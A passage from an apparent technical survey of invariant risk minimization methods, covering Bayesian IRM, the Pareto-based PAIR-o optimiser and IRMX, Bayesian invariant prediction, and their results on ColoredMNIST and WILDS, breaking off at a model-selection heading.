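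Lin and colleagues also describe a simpler version in which, as in IRMv1, the featurizer produces the logit and the classifier is a single number. The mean of $q$ stays at 1.0, and the user tunes its spread by hand. A small gradient step of size $\eta$ lowers the expected risk by about $\eta$ times its squared slope, so the BIRM penalty is close to an IRMv1 penalty on a risk averaged over random multipliers near 1.

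### Why the draws share their noise

The penalty is a small difference between two noisy averages. Suppose $q$ has a mean of 1.00, the two environments' posteriors have means of 1.01 and 0.99, and all three distributions have a standard deviation of 0.1. Near its optimum, the negative log likelihood is $50(w - 1.01)^2$ in one environment and $50(w - 0.99)^2$ in the other, plus constants. The true penalty is $2 \times 50 \times 0.01^2 = 0.01$.

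One set of draws gives very different estimates depending on whether the noise is shared. Here the shared noise is half a standard deviation upwards:

| Noise | Draw from $q$ | Draw for environment 1 | Draw for environment 2 | Estimated penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1.05 | 0.89 | 1.02 | −0.505 |
| Shared | 1.05 | 1.06 | 1.04 | 0.010 |

With separate noise, the estimate from one set of draws has a standard deviation of about 1.7. Reducing that to 0.01 would take about 30,000 sets. With shared noise, the errors are −0.05 in one environment and +0.05 in the other. In this example, they cancel exactly for any draw. In a real network the log likelihood is not exactly quadratic, so some noise remains.

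More data does not solve the problem with separate noise, because as the posterior narrows, the log likelihood sums over more examples and steepens by a matching amount. Lin and colleagues proved that with invariant features and $K$ draws, the variance tends to a constant divided by $K$ under separate noise and to zero under shared noise.

Their ablation on 20,000 ColoredMNIST images is consistent with this. The full method scored 67.0%, and separate noise lowered this to 63.9%. Replacing the single gradient step with a full fit made little difference, scoring 67.3%. Using single classifiers instead of distributions gave 57.3%, close to the score of ordinary IRMv1.

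### Results with little data and large networks

BIRM outperformed the other methods on ColoredMNIST by a small margin with the full dataset and by a large margin with less data. The other methods were ERM, IRMv1, V-REx, InvRat (which trains separate classifiers to estimate the violation of invariance) and DILU, an earlier Bayesian method.

| Training images | BIRM (%) | Best other method (%) | Network without colour (%) |
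|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 70.0 | 69.1 (V-REx) | 72.5 |
| 30,000 | 69.1 | 66.9 (V-REx) | 70.2 |
| 20,000 | 67.0 | 63.4 (V-REx) | 69.5 |
| 15,000 | 66.8 | 56.5 (V-REx) | 68.1 |
| 10,000 | 66.4 | 43.2 (V-REx) | 67.0 |
| 5,000 | 60.0 | 43.8 (DILU) | 64.2 |

With 10,000 images, widening the hidden layers from 64 to 1,024 units lowered BIRM's accuracy only from 67.4% to 63.5%, while V-REx lost more than 20 points. Under BIRM, the share of predictions that changed when colours were swapped also fell towards zero together with the penalty.

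With a ResNet-18, BIRM scored 78.1 ± 0.6% on ColoredObject and 59.3 ± 2.3% on CifarMnist. InvRat was the best of the other methods on both, with 73.5 ± 1.5% and 52.3 ± 0.9%. On CifarMnist, BIRM was still 24 points below a network trained without the spurious feature. Sparse IRM later scored higher on both tasks, though with a different training recipe.

Training with BIRM took 1.5 times as long as with IRMv1 for the small ColoredMNIST network, but only 1.1 times as long for the ResNet-18, because the extra computation involves only the classifier. Prediction needs no sampling or extra computation. BIRM still needs a penalty weight, λ, and a switching time. Lin and colleagues set λ to 10,000 in all their experiments and found that performance was not sensitive to λ above 1,000.

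### Comparison with weight decay and early stopping

If BIRM only prevents overfitting, cheaper methods might do the same. Lin and colleagues tested this on 10,000 ColoredMNIST images:

| Method | Weight decay | Early stopping | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 0 | no | 95.2 | 21.8 |
| IRMv1 | 0.001 | no | 86.4 | 35.6 |
| IRMv1 | 0.001 | yes | 84.2 | 41.9 |
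| IRMv1 | 0.01 | no | 65.3 | 49.8 |
| IRMv1 | 0.01 | yes | 63.6 | 50.7 |
| IRMv1 | 0.1 | no | 50.5 | 50.4 |
| BIRM | 0.001 | no | 66.7 | 66.4 |

The best IRMv1 run reached 50.7%, almost 16 points below BIRM. The run with the strongest weight decay appears to have collapsed, since its training accuracy is also at chance.

IRMv1 with a weight decay of 0.01 fitted the training data about as closely as BIRM but scored 17 points lower on the test. Less memorisation alone therefore does not explain BIRM's advantage. However, the search was coarse. It varied weight decay by factors of ten and used only one value of λ, while BIRM had its own noise level to tune.

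### What stops the featurizer from memorising

Only the classifier is Bayesian. The featurizer has ordinary weights and nearly all of the network's capacity, so it can still memorise images. A distribution over classifiers does not necessarily reveal this memorisation.

The likelihood of a classifier depends only on the features and labels of the training examples. If a network follows colour but has memorised the 5% of images it needs to reach 90% accuracy in both environments, its outputs have the same relation to the labels in both. The posteriors over classifiers therefore match and the exact penalty is zero, although the network still fails when the colours reverse.

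The one-step version behaves almost the same way. The following values are for the two-bit problem, with a classifier centred at 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The penalty is the squared slope of the averaged risk:

| Network | Penalty with one classifier | Penalty after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Digit, nothing memorised | 0 | below 0.0001 |
| Colour, nothing memorised | 0.0075 | 0.0076 |
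| Colour, 5% memorised | 0 | 0.0002 |
| Colour, everything memorised | 0.0002 | 0.0009 |

Averaging makes the penalty for complete memorisation about four times larger, but it is still far below the penalty for a network whose predictions follow colour. Slightly larger logits would remove the 0.0002 as well.

Averaging changes so little because the loss is almost quadratic over the range of the noise. For an exactly quadratic loss, noise of equal width raises both expected risks by the same amount, so the gap between them does not change. Regression with squared loss meets this condition, yet BIRM did much better than IRMv1 there too, with a test error of 3.86 against 13.75 when given 500 examples. If Lin and colleagues used equal widths in that experiment, the improvement must have come from something other than the gap. One candidate is the risk term, where random multipliers add an amount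 proportional to the squared outputs and so discourage large outputs.

BIRM did prevent memorisation in practice, since its training and test accuracies with 10,000 images were almost equal. The random multipliers may make it harder to fit individual images, as the random masks in Sparse IRM may do. Testing this would require running IRMv1 with the same noise in the risk term but a single classifier in the penalty, which the ablation does not include. Comparing the penalty on training and held-out examples is therefore still worthwhile.

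Later evidence also suggests caution in using BIRM's training penalty to judge test performance. Yoshida and Slavakis combined BIRM with their extrapolated penalties on ColoredMNIST. The resulting models had IRMv1 penalties similar to the original BIRM's on the training environments, but their test performance differed. The original's test performance stayed nearly constant over the last 50 epochs while its training penalty fluctuated.

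### Independent comparisons

Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, compared seven methods on ColoredMNIST, averaging accuracy over several test environments with different colour correlations. With all 50,000 images in each batch, BIRM scored highest at 67.9%, less than 0.1 points ahead of Fishr, while V-REx scored 67.4% and IRMv1 67.1%. Every method scored higher with small batches, where Sparse IRM reached 68.8%, BIRM 68.7% and IRMv1 68.3%.

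They attribute the improvement to the randomness of small batches, which helps training escape poor solutions. BIRM adds randomness of its own, which may be why it improved less than IRMv1. Lin and colleagues also found a lead of less than one point at this dataset size, so the comparison does not test the large gains they reported with little data.

*Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (Yoshida and Naganuma, 2024) evaluates confidence as well as accuracy, using the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. IRM requires the label to have the same relation to the model's output in every environment, so a model that satisfies it should be equally overconfident in all of them. The variance of the ECE across environments is therefore a rough measure of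 how far a model is from invariance.

On ColoredMNIST, BIRM and IRMv1 had similar calibration errors in training and test environments, while ERM was much worse calibrated on the test. The results were less favourable to BIRM on three datasets in which the appearance of the images changes. These were RMNIST, which contains rotated digits, PACS, which mixes photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, and VLCS, whose images come from four existing datasets. The table includes IB-IRM, which adds a penalty on the variance of the features to IRMv1:

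| Measure | ERM | IRMv1 | IB-IRM | BIRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy, RMNIST (%) | 88.3 | 89.7 | 85.4 | 87.6 |
| Test accuracy, PACS (%) | 73.8 | 76.9 | 75.5 | 67.2 |
| Test accuracy, VLCS (%) | 70.0 | 67.7 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| Average test ECE (points) | 10.2 | 13.8 | 7.5 | 11.0 |
| Average variance of ECE across environments | 13.4 | 31.1 | 9.4 | 20.2 |

BIRM's average accuracy of 75.0% was the lowest of the six methods in the study, mainly because of its accuracy on PACS. It was better calibrated than IRMv1 on average, but less well calibrated than ERM and IB-IRM.

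These accuracies do not show the best each method can do. To compare calibration fairly, Yoshida and Naganuma stopped training at a validation accuracy chosen to make the methods' test accuracies as similar as possible. Their version of BIRM also averages the IRMv1 penalty over five noisy classifiers. If the code squares each gradient before averaging, even the ideal digit predictor has a penalty of about 0.002 at a noise level of 0.2, and a large λ would shrink its outputs.

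Another limitation is that the calibration measure, ECE, ignores the direction of the error. In the two-bit problem, the colour predictor is overconfident in one training environment and underconfident by the same amount in the other, so its ECE is the same in both and the problem shows up only in the test environment.

BIRM's lead therefore holds on ColoredMNIST, where it is small at full dataset size, but not on these other datasets.

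### Other uses of Bayesian inference for invariance

DILU, the earlier Bayesian method in Lin and colleagues' comparison, treats more of the network as uncertain, using distributions for both the classifier and the layer that produces its features. *A Bit More Bayesian* (Xiao, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reported the best average accuracy on four image benchmarks with this method. On ColoredMNIST, however, DILU scored only between 43% and 52%.

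Lin and colleagues blame its training objective, which matches the outputs for pairs of examples that share a label but come from different environments. Because of the label noise in ColoredMNIST, 37.5% of these pairs contain digits from different classes. Matching their outputs discourages the network from using shape.

A more recent method asks which of a given list of variables are invariant. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, returned to the original problem of invariant causal prediction. Their method, Bayesian Invariant Prediction (BIP), computes a posterior over subsets $z$ of the variables:

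$$p(z \mid D) \propto p(z) \prod_{e} \prod_{i} r_i^e(z)$$

The ratio $r_i^e(z)$ is the probability that a model fitted to the pooled data assigns to the observed label of example $i$, divided by the probability assigned by a model fitted to environment $e$ alone. Both models use only the selected variables. If the subset is invariant, the two models agree and the ratio is close to 1. Otherwise the environment's own model fits better, and the product of the ratios shrinks as examples are added.

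In the two-bit problem, selecting colour alone multiplies the posterior by about 0.99 per example on average. After 100 examples per environment the factor is about 0.14, and after 1,000 it is about two billionths. The ratio stays at 1 for the digit. It also stays at 1 for the empty subset, because the two labels are equally common in both environments, much as a constant predictor satisfies an invariance penalty. The posterior would therefore be split between the digit and the empty subset. Wu and colleagues prove that BIP finds the right subset with enough data, but only if exactly one subset is invariant.

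BIP models uncertainty about which variables to use, whereas BIRM models uncertainty about the classifier's weights. BIP fits one fixed model for each subset of variables and does not account for the uncertainty in that fit, which Wu and colleagues name as a limitation for small samples.

Checking every subset is impossible for long lists of variables, so they also developed a variational version that learns a separate probability for each one. They applied it to measurements of 6,170 yeast genes, using 262 samples without deletions and 1,479 with one gene deleted. The task was to predict which deletions would change the activity of a target gene. The method made 371 correct predictions, against 67 for invariant causal prediction, which first had to reduce the list to ten candidates per target.

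All these experiments used linear models with Gaussian noise and variables that already had a meaning. Individual pixels have no such meaning, and one unit in a trained network can mix shape and colour, in which case no subset of units would be invariant. Applying BIP to images would first require a featurizer that separates shape from colour.

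## Treating the risk and the penalties as separate objectives

Most of the methods so far add the penalty to the risk with a weight λ and minimise the total. Multi-objective optimisation instead treats them as separate quantities and looks for a good trade-off. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to IRM in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*. They attribute IRM's practical failures to two problems. The IRMv1 penalty can favour the wrong predictor at every weight, and fixed weights can be a poor way to reach the right one.

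### Gradient conflict

Let $g_R$ be the gradient of the risk with respect to the model's parameters, and $g_P$ the gradient of the penalty. The two gradients conflict when their inner product is negative:

$$g_R \cdot g_P < 0$$

A small gradient step on the risk, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the penalty by about $-\eta\, g_R \cdot g_P$. When the gradients conflict, this change is positive, so lowering the risk raises the penalty. A step on the penalty likewise raises the risk.

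The standard two-bit problem gives a one-dimensional example when the digit logit is fixed at ln 3 and only the colour logit $t$ is trained. At $t = 0.5$, the slope of the risk is about −0.173 and that of the V-REx penalty is about +0.0014. The slopes have opposite signs at every $t$ between 0 and the ERM value of 1.73, so no change in $t$ lowers both. With a fixed λ, training settles where the slope of the risk and λ times the slope of the penalty cancel.

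Chen and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the ERM gradient and the gradients of seven penalties, averaged over 50 epochs after pretraining. The similarity was low for all seven, and they concluded that the penalties generally conflict with ERM. However, a low similarity is not necessarily negative. If two gradients are perpendicular, their similarity is zero, and a single step can still lower both objectives.

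### Dominance and the Pareto front

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A model is Pareto optimal if no other model dominates it, and the objective values of all such models form the Pareto front.

Suppose three models have the values (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0) on two objectives, where lower is better. None dominates another, so all three are Pareto optimal. If the first objective has a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and the second has a weight $1-w$, the weighted sums are $1-w$, 0.6 and $w$. Either $w$ or $1-w$ is at most 0.5, so the middle model never has the lowest sum.

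This front is non-convex, because the middle point lies above the straight line between the other two. The user can instead find the middle model by minimising the larger of the two objectives, which is 1, 0.6 and 1 for the three models. Multiplying each objective by a chosen number before taking the larger one lets the user reach other points on the front too.

### A spurious predictor with no IRMv1 penalty

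In 2021, Kamath and colleagues showed that IRMv1 can select a predictor that uses colour even with unlimited data and training environments. They describe each two-bit environment by a pair $(\alpha, \beta)$, where $\alpha$ is the probability that the digit disagrees with the label and $\beta$ the probability that the colour does. Their worked example uses (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.25). Chen and colleagues illustrate the same failure with (0.1, 0.11) and (0.1, 0.4), where the reliability of colour varies more between environments.

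Take labels of +1 and −1 and half the squared error as the loss. Let $a$ be the output when digit and colour both indicate +1, and $b$ the output when the digit indicates +1 and the colour −1. Reversing both bits reverses the output. The IRMv1 penalty is zero in an environment when the average squared output equals the average of output times label:

$$(0.9 - 0.8\beta)\,a^2 + (0.1 + 0.8\beta)\,b^2 = (0.9 - \beta)\,a + (\beta - 0.1)\,b$$

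Both sides are linear in $\beta$, so if the equation holds in two environments, it holds in all of them. Equating the coefficients of $\beta$ gives $0.8(b^2 - a^2) = b - a$, so either $a = b$ or $a + b = 1.25$.

If $a = b$, the remaining terms give either the constant zero predictor or the digit predictor, which has $a = b = 0.8$. If $a + b = 1.25$, they give $a = 0.956$ and $b = 0.294$, or the same values swapped. Kamath and colleagues call the solution with $a = 0.956$ $f_1$. Its output depends on colour, but its IRMv1 penalty is zero in every environment of this family.

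The following values are for the environments (0.1, 0.11) and (0.1, 0.4), with a test environment in which colour is wrong 90% of the time:

| Predictor | $a$ | $b$ | Risk, first environment | Risk, second environment | Mean risk | Mean IRMv1 penalty | Variance of risks | Test risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant zero | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Digit | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0 | 0 | 0.180 |
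| $f_1$ | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.121 | 0.217 | 0.169 | 0 | 0.0023 | 0.382 |
| ERM | 0.927 | 0.510 | 0.136 | 0.187 | 0.162 | 0.00008 | 0.0007 | 0.276 |

The digit predictor and $f_1$ both have zero penalty, but $f_1$ has the lower mean risk, so it dominates the digit predictor. The digit predictor is therefore not on the Pareto front of mean risk and IRMv1 penalty. No λ can make it optimal, and a better optimiser for these two objectives would not help. Raising λ makes the model rely more on colour, because it moves the solution from ERM towards $f_1$, where $a$ and $b$ are further apart.

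Chen and colleagues also state that the digit predictor is not on the Pareto front when the risks of the two environments are treated as separate objectives alongside the penalty. This is true for the original pair of environments, (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.25), where $f_1$ has the lower risk in both, but not for their own pair, where $f_1$ has a higher risk than the digit predictor in the second environment (0.217 versus 0.180).

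The failure requires extra solutions such as $f_1$. With squared loss, these exist only when the digit disagrees with the label less than about 14.6% of the time or more than about 85.4%, so the standard ColoredMNIST task, at 25%, does not have them. For the family with 10% label noise, $f_1$ beats the digit predictor as long as the average $\beta$ is below about 0.29. Kamath and colleagues found a similar failure for cross-entropy with 5% label noise.

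In the two-bit problem, $f_1$ is also as accurate as the digit predictor. Both $a$ and $b$ are positive, so the digit determines every prediction, and only the confidence of $f_1$ is wrong. Accuracy can fall with real images, where an ambiguous digit may give too little evidence to outweigh the colour.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* describes a related failure in a more general model. Under mild conditions, some predictor that uses only non-invariant features satisfies the IRM constraint and has a lower risk than the best invariant predictor. The alternatives to IRM proposed by 2020 fail in similar settings.

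### Adding the V-REx penalty

To put the digit predictor back on the front, Chen and colleagues add the V-REx penalty as a third objective and call the result IRMX:

$$\min_{\Phi}\; \big(R,\; P_{\text{IRMv1}},\; P_{\text{V-REx}}\big)$$

Here $R$ is the mean risk over the training environments. The digit predictor has the same risk in both, so its V-REx penalty is zero, while $f_1$ has a penalty of 0.0023. Since $f_1$ is now worse on one objective, it no longer dominates the digit predictor.

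The strength of this correction depends on how different the environments are. In a weighted sum, the digit predictor beats $f_1$ once the weight on the V-REx penalty exceeds about 4.8. For the original pair of environments, the risks of $f_1$ are 0.151 and 0.167, which are so close that the weight must exceed about 306.

Chen and colleagues motivate the addition by extrapolation. At the digit predictor, slightly raising $a$ and lowering $b$ would reduce the risk in both training environments, so no positively weighted average of the two risks has its minimum there. An average with weights of −0.34 on the first risk and 1.34 on the second does, and it corresponds to an environment in which colour is right half the time and so carries no information about the label. V-REx comes from the same idea of preparing for mixtures with negative weights.

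They proved that in any two-bit family with constant label noise $\alpha$, the predictors with zero IRMv1 penalty and zero V-REx penalty are exactly the invariant ones. The proof has several limits:

- It covers predictors that reverse their output when both bits reverse. Without this restriction, squared loss allows a whole circle of other predictors with zero penalties, although the digit predictor still has the lowest risk among them.
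- Both penalties must be exactly zero, which noisy samples rarely allow.
- The constant zero predictor still satisfies both conditions.
- The label noise must be the same in every environment. Where it differs, as in the earlier regression example, a large weight on the V-REx penalty pushes the model away from the invariant predictor.

In the two-bit problem, V-REx is sufficient without IRMv1, because the digit predictor has the lowest risk among predictors whose risks have zero variance across environments. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and give an empirical reason for keeping both penalties. As they made the two ColoredMNIST training environments more alike, V-REx's accuracy fell more sharply than IRMv1's, because the gradient of the variance vanishes as the risks converge.

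Fixed weights can also approach the digit predictor in this problem. As both weights grow, the predictor that minimises the weighted sum approaches the one with the lowest risk among those with zero penalties, which is the digit predictor. A non-convex front therefore cannot explain why fixed weights fail here. Any advantage of a multi-objective solver must come from how it trains, for example by avoiding a steep loss surface early on.

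### How PAIR-o chooses the weights

PAIR-o is the optimiser that Chen and colleagues built for IRMX. The user supplies a preference $p_i$ for each objective, and the optimiser looks for a Pareto-optimal model at which $p_i L_i$, preference times loss, is the same for all of them. Training has two phases. The first is ordinary ERM. The second uses an existing solver called EPO (exact Pareto optimal search), by Mahapatra and Rajan, and repeats these operations:

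1. Draw a batch from each training environment, and compute the three losses $L_i$ and their gradients $g_i$.
2. Multiply each loss by its preference and compute its share of the total, $\hat{L}_i = p_i L_i / \sum_j p_j L_j$. At the preferred solution, every share is 1/3.
3. Measure the imbalance as the divergence of the shares from 1/3, $\mu = \sum_i \hat{L}_i \ln(3 \hat{L}_i)$.
4. Give each objective an adjustment $p_i\,(\ln(3\hat{L}_i) - \mu)$. This is positive for an objective that needs to fall relative to the others and negative for one that may rise.
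5. Solve a small linear programme for non-negative weights $c_i$ that add up to one. The combined gradient should match the adjustments as closely as possible, but the step must not raise the objective with the largest $p_i L_i$.
6. Update the parameters with the gradient $\sum_i c_i g_i$.

The multiplier rule for constrained training accumulates past violations, whereas this solver computes new weights from the current losses and gradients at every step.

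The default preference for ERM, IRMv1 and V-REx is $(1, 10^{10}, 10^{12})$. In the standard two-bit problem, multiplying the ERM predictor's risk, IRMv1 penalty and V-REx penalty by these preferences gives 0.354, 33 million and 4.7 billion. The V-REx term is 99.3% of the total, and V-REx is the only objective with a positive adjustment, so the second phase starts by lowering the V-REx penalty.

Exact balance at this preference would require tiny penalties, such as a V-REx penalty of about $5.6 \times 10^{-13}$ for a risk of 0.562. Even with 25,000 images per environment, sampling noise alone gives the digit predictor an average penalty about eight million times larger. In practice, the preference therefore makes the solver keep lowering the penalties and does not set a stopping point. Chen and colleagues choose large preference values because low penalties are usually necessary for good OOD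 performance. They give V-REx the larger preference because it is easier to optimise than IRMv1.

The solver needs a separate gradient for each objective, which is computationally demanding for a large network. A version that needs less computation finds the three weights using only the gradients of the classifier, usually the last layer, then applies them to the loss for the whole network. On ColoredMNIST, this version did at least as well as the full one. For two of the larger datasets, Chen and colleagues also froze the featurizer after the ERM phase to save memory.

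In the ColoredMNIST experiments, PAIR-o's second phase uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, because Adam's rescaling would change the direction that the solver has chosen. EPO accepts only non-negative losses, but the unbiased estimate of the IRMv1 penalty can be negative because it multiplies gradients from two independent batches. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply negative estimates by a small negative constant, which biases the penalty and adds another setting to tune.

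### Results on ColoredMNIST

Chen and colleagues tested PAIR-o on the standard task and on a modified version with the original failure case, (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.25). They averaged ten runs and chose settings on a validation set with the same distribution as the test environment:

| Method | Standard (%) | Modified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.1 ± 0.9 | 73.3 ± 0.9 |
| IRMv1 | 67.3 ± 1.9 | 76.8 ± 3.2 |
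| V-REx | 68.6 ± 0.7 | 82.9 ± 1.3 |
| IRMX, fixed weights | 65.8 ± 2.9 | 81.6 ± 2.0 |
| PAIR-o, all gradients | 68.6 ± 0.9 | 83.7 ± 1.2 |
| PAIR-o, classifier gradients | 69.2 ± 0.7 | 83.7 ± 1.2 |
| Network without colour | 72.2 ± 0.2 | 86.5 ± 0.3 |

PAIR-o clearly improves on IRMv1 in the modified task, by 6.9 points, but V-REx alone improves on IRMv1 by 6.1. The evidence that PAIR-o beats V-REx is weak. Its lead over V-REx is 0.6 points on the standard task (about 1.9 standard errors) and 0.8 points on the modified one (about 1.4 standard errors). In a second set of runs on different hardware, the lead was only about 0.3 points on each task.

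The comparison with fixed weights is more favourable to PAIR-o. In the table, IRMX uses the same weight for both penalties, which could have put it at a disadvantage, so Chen and colleagues also searched the two weights separately, from 1 to 1,000,000, at six pretraining lengths. None of these combinations did better than PAIR-o.

PAIR-o made the largest difference when several penalties were combined. With IRMv1, V-REx, Fishr and IB (the feature-variance penalty from IB-IRM) together, fixed weights gave 50.0 ± 0.3% accuracy on the standard task, which is chance, while PAIR-o reached 66.9 ± 1.8%. With IRMv1 and IGA, PAIR-o raised accuracy from 51.2 ± 3.7% to 66.2 ± 2.3%. PAIR-o can thus keep an unfavourable combination from reducing accuracy to about chance, but neither combination beat V-REx alone. For IRMv1 with CLOvE, PAIR-o did slightly worse than fixed weights on both tasks.

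Chen and colleagues also repeated the experiment that starts from a network trained without colour. On the modified task, IRMv1, IRMX with fixed weights and IGA all lost invariance, while V-REx and PAIR-o kept it. Zhang and colleagues had seen V-REx drift towards colour on the standard task. Unlike them, Chen and colleagues used SGD, because Adam takes large steps even when gradients are tiny. The different result for V-REx suggests that the optimiser caused part of the earlier drift. But a network that starts out invariant also stays invariant if its weights hardly change, and Chen and colleagues note that the gradient of the V-REx penalty nearly vanishes at this starting point.

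A regression experiment tested the same methods outside the training data. The target was $\sin(X_1) + 1$, and a second input, $X_2$, was irrelevant. When the training points came from two rectangles, IRMv1, V-REx and IRMX partly learned to ignore $X_2$. When they came from two Gaussian clouds, all three failed to do so. PAIR-o came close to ignoring $X_2$ in both cases. The evidence is mainly plots of the best runs, so it does not show how often PAIR-o succeeds.

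### Results on WILDS

Chen and colleagues compared nine methods on six WILDS datasets. The table shows the most relevant ones, including LISA, a data augmentation method. For PovertyMap, a dataset for predicting wealth from satellite images, the measure is the correlation between predicted and true wealth, taken for urban or rural areas, whichever is lower. The other datasets use the same measures as before.

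| Dataset | ERM | IRMv1 | V-REx | LISA | IRMX, fixed weights | PAIR-o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 ± 6.4 | 64.2 ± 8.1 | 71.5 ± 8.3 | 74.7 ± 6.1 | 67.0 ± 6.6 | 74.0 ± 7.0 |
| CivilComments | 56.0 ± 3.6 | 66.3 ± 2.1 | 64.9 ± 1.2 | 70.8 ± 1.0 | 74.3 ± 0.8 | 75.2 ± 0.7 |
| FMoW | 32.3 ± 1.3 | 30.0 ± 1.4 | 27.2 ± 0.8 | 33.5 ± 0.7 | 33.7 ± 0.8 | 35.5 ± 1.1 |
| iWildCam | 30.8 ± 1.3 | 15.1 ± 4.9 | 27.6 ± 0.7 | 24.0 ± 0.5 | 26.6 ± 0.9 | 27.9 ± 0.7 |
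| PovertyMap | 0.45 ± 0.06 | 0.43 ± 0.07 | 0.40 ± 0.06 | 0.48 ± 0.07 | 0.45 ± 0.04 | 0.47 ± 0.06 |
| RxRx1 | 29.9 ± 0.4 | 8.2 ± 0.8 | 7.5 ± 0.8 | 31.9 ± 0.8 | 28.7 ± 0.2 | 28.8 ± 0.1 |
| Average rank (lower is better) | 4.50 | 7.67 | 7.00 | 2.67 | 4.00 | 2.17 |

PAIR-o has the best average rank, at 2.17. LISA's published rank of 2.67 seems to be an error, since the scores of the nine methods give it 3.00. But average rank doesn't reflect the size of each difference, and PAIR-o and LISA each beat the other on three datasets.

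PAIR-o's gains over ERM on Camelyon17 and PovertyMap are within the error bars, and it does worse than ERM on iWildCam and RxRx1. It clearly outperforms ERM on CivilComments and FMoW, but most of its 19-point gain on CivilComments does not depend on the solver, because IRMX with fixed weights gains 18 points.

IRMv1's scores of 8.2% on RxRx1 and 15.1 on iWildCam are far below PAIR-o's, probably more because of missing pretraining than because of the fixed weight. PAIR-o starts with thousands of steps of ERM, whereas Chen and colleagues took most of the baseline scores from earlier papers. In the later FeAT experiments, IRMv1 after ERM pretraining scored 30.1% and 28.8 on the same datasets, slightly above PAIR-o's scores here.

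### How much tuning remains

PAIR-o replaces the penalty weights with preferences, though on a simple problem either can select the same solution. In the earlier example of the colour logit $t$ with the V-REx penalty, every $t$ between 0 and 1.73 is Pareto optimal, and the preference determines which one the solver should reach. A preference of 1,000 for the penalty gives $t = 0.56$, and a preference of 100,000 gives $t = 0.06$. A fixed λ of about 1,430 also gives $t = 0.06$.

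A preference is still easier to use if the result depends on it less. To test how much the result depends on the preferences, Chen and colleagues varied those for IRMv1 and V-REx on both ColoredMNIST tasks, with the learning rate fixed at 0.01 and the ERM phase at 150 epochs. Accuracy stayed high as long as the preferences were within a reasonable range and the one for V-REx was larger. They also report that PAIR-o performed well at different pretraining lengths, although pretraining length strongly affected IRMv1.

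On WILDS, PAIR-o was less robust. Chen and colleagues tuned the IRMv1 preference for each dataset, choosing $10^8$ for three, $10^{10}$ for one and $10^{12}$ for two. They also tuned the constant for negative estimates. They found that the performance of IRMv1 and V-REx correlated strongly with their relative preferences.

Performance can also depend heavily on the choice of fixed weights. In a search over nine pairs of weights on FMoW, IRMX scored from 13.1% to 34.4%, while PAIR-o scored 35.5%. On CivilComments, IRMX varied less, from 70.1% to 74.3%, while PAIR-o scored 75.2%. A solver that adapts its weights is most useful when a full search would take too much compute and a bad weight would sharply lower the score.

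The theory gives little help in choosing a preference. Chen and colleagues proved that with enough data, PAIR-o finds an approximate solution even if the preference is imprecise, but the number of examples required grows with the square of the largest preference. If losses are at most 1 and the values of $p_i L_i$ may differ by at most 1, a preference of $10^{12}$ requires more than $10^{25}$ examples. Allowing a larger difference reduces that number, but to reduce it to 50,000, the allowed difference would have to be so large that a predictor based on colour would qualify as a solution.

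PAIR-o also does not prevent memorisation. In the standard two-bit problem, the network that follows colour and has memorised 5% of its training images scores zero on both penalties and has a lower training risk than the digit predictor. It therefore dominates the digit predictor on all the data given to the solver, so PAIR-o users still need to compute the penalties on held-out examples.

### Other solvers and later work

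The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) does not require a preference among the objectives. At each iteration, it finds the weighted average of the objectives' gradients with the smallest norm. A small step against this vector lowers every objective unless the vector is zero, in which case MGDA stops because the model satisfies a necessary condition for Pareto optimality.

This makes MGDA unsuitable after a long ERM phase. At the ERM solution the gradient of the risk is zero, so the shortest average of the gradients is also zero and MGDA stops there, at a model that relies on colour. The ERM solution is Pareto optimal, since no model has a lower risk. A solver can leave it only by letting the risk rise, and in EPO the preference determines when that happens.

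Gradient projection, another method from multi-task learning, removes the conflicting part of each gradient. If $g_R$ and $g_P$ conflict, it replaces $g_P$ with

$$g_P - \frac{g_P \cdot g_R}{\lVert g_R \rVert^2}\, g_R$$

and treats $g_R$ in the same way. The new penalty gradient is perpendicular to $g_R$, so a small step along it has almost no effect on the risk. When the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, as they do for the colour logit, both projections are zero and training stalls close to the ERM solution. In a large network, where gradients are rarely exactly opposite, projection could make more progress. Chen and colleagues compared PAIR-o only with fixed weights, so their results do not show how it would do against MGDA or projection.

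In 2024, Yoshida and Naganuma included PAIR-o's objective in their calibration study. On ColoredMNIST, models trained with it had similar calibration errors in training and test environments, but so did models trained with IRMv1, IB-IRM and BIRM. The result therefore supports using an invariance penalty more than it supports using a Pareto solver.

*Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) applies Pareto optimisation to the environments themselves. Each environment's objective is the inner product between its gradient and a common gradient, so training favours update directions shared across environments. The paper's risk bound holds for test environments within the convex hull of the training ones, meaning those whose distribution is a mixture of the training distributions. The bound may suit a new hospital that resembles a blend of the old ones, but it does not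 cover the standard ColoredMNIST test. There, colour predicts the label correctly 80% and 90% of the time in the training environments but only 10% of the time in the test environment, and no mixture of the first two can produce the third.

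## Selecting a model and diagnosing a failed run

Training with an invariance penalty produces many candidate models, one for each combination of penalty weight, switching time, seed and checkpoint, and the user has to pick one without labels from the new environment. The usual choice is the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, but this can favour the predictors that the penalty is meant to rule out. In the two-bit version of ColoredMNIST, a predictor that follows colour is 85% accurate on such data and the digit predictor only 75%. Choosing by test accuracy avoids this problem, but the results don't measure what a user could achieve without labels from the test environment, and a user who had those labels could simply train on them.

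### Three selection rules on one benchmark

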